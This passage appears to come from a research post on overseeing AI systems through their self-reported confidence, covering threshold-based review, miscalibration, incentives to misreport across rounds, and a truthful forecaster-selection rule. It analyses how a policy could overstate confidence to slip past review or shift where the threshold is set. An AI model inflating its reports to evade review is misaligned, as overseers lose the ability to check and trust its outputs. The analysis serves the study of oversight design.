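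In both papers' setups, all responses in a group had the same outcome. When a policy gives both right and wrong answers to a question, the spread depends much less on whether a particular answer is right, so the distortion should be smaller. The full distortion should return when the policy gives the same answer every time, and in that case disagreement between samples can't be used to detect errors either.

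This overconfidence could easily be mistaken for an attempt to escape review. If an overseer made that mistake and raised the threshold, the reports would keep climbing towards 1 wherever she set it. Dropping the division is an easy fix, and it makes sense to try it before looking for a hidden stake.

### Reports that affect later rounds

Retuning the threshold creates another incentive to misreport, because current reports influence where the threshold is set later. Suppose a policy reports 0.75 for answers that are right 85% of the time. The overseer may conclude that answers reported at 0.75 are safe and lower the threshold, so that weaker answers can then avoid review with a smaller overstatement. A proof that covers one answer at a time doesn't rule out this incentive.

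Ordinary training gives a model little reason to plan this far ahead, because each reward reaches only the response that earned it. Ye and colleagues had models forecast the same event on several dates, but scored each forecast separately and gave it no credit for helping later ones. A version that could carry a notebook from date to date did slightly worse than the version without one, and they suggest the missing credit as the reason. Longer-term incentives can still arise when a developer compares whole models over many rounds and keeps the one with the best total score.

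*No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts* (Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi, 2025) presents a selection rule for forecasters who care about being chosen in any future round. Choosing whoever has the lowest total penalty would encourage forecasters to gamble with dishonest reports. The rule instead draws one forecaster at random for each past round and gives that forecaster a mark with probability 1/2 + ℓ/4, where ℓ is the forecaster's penalty in that round under a proper score. It then chooses the forecaster with the fewest marks. Honest reports minimise the expected penalty, and therefore the chance of a mark, so they maximise the forecaster's chance of being chosen in every later round.

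The randomness slows learning but doesn't prevent it. Over T rounds with N forecasters, the total penalty exceeds the best forecaster's by at most √(TN), up to a logarithmic factor, so the average gap per round shrinks to zero. Another version receives only the chosen forecaster's report, and its total gap grows as T^(2/3)N^(1/3), again up to a logarithmic factor.

However, the incentive is weak. With a true chance of 0.7, reporting 0.8 instead of 0.7 raises a drawn forecaster's chance of a mark from 55.25% to 55.5%, so a modest outside stake could outweigh it. The guarantee also requires that every outcome become known and that each forecaster believe the rounds are independent. Both are doubtful in a review pipeline, where most confident answers go unchecked and a model that misunderstands a topic will be wrong about it repeatedly.
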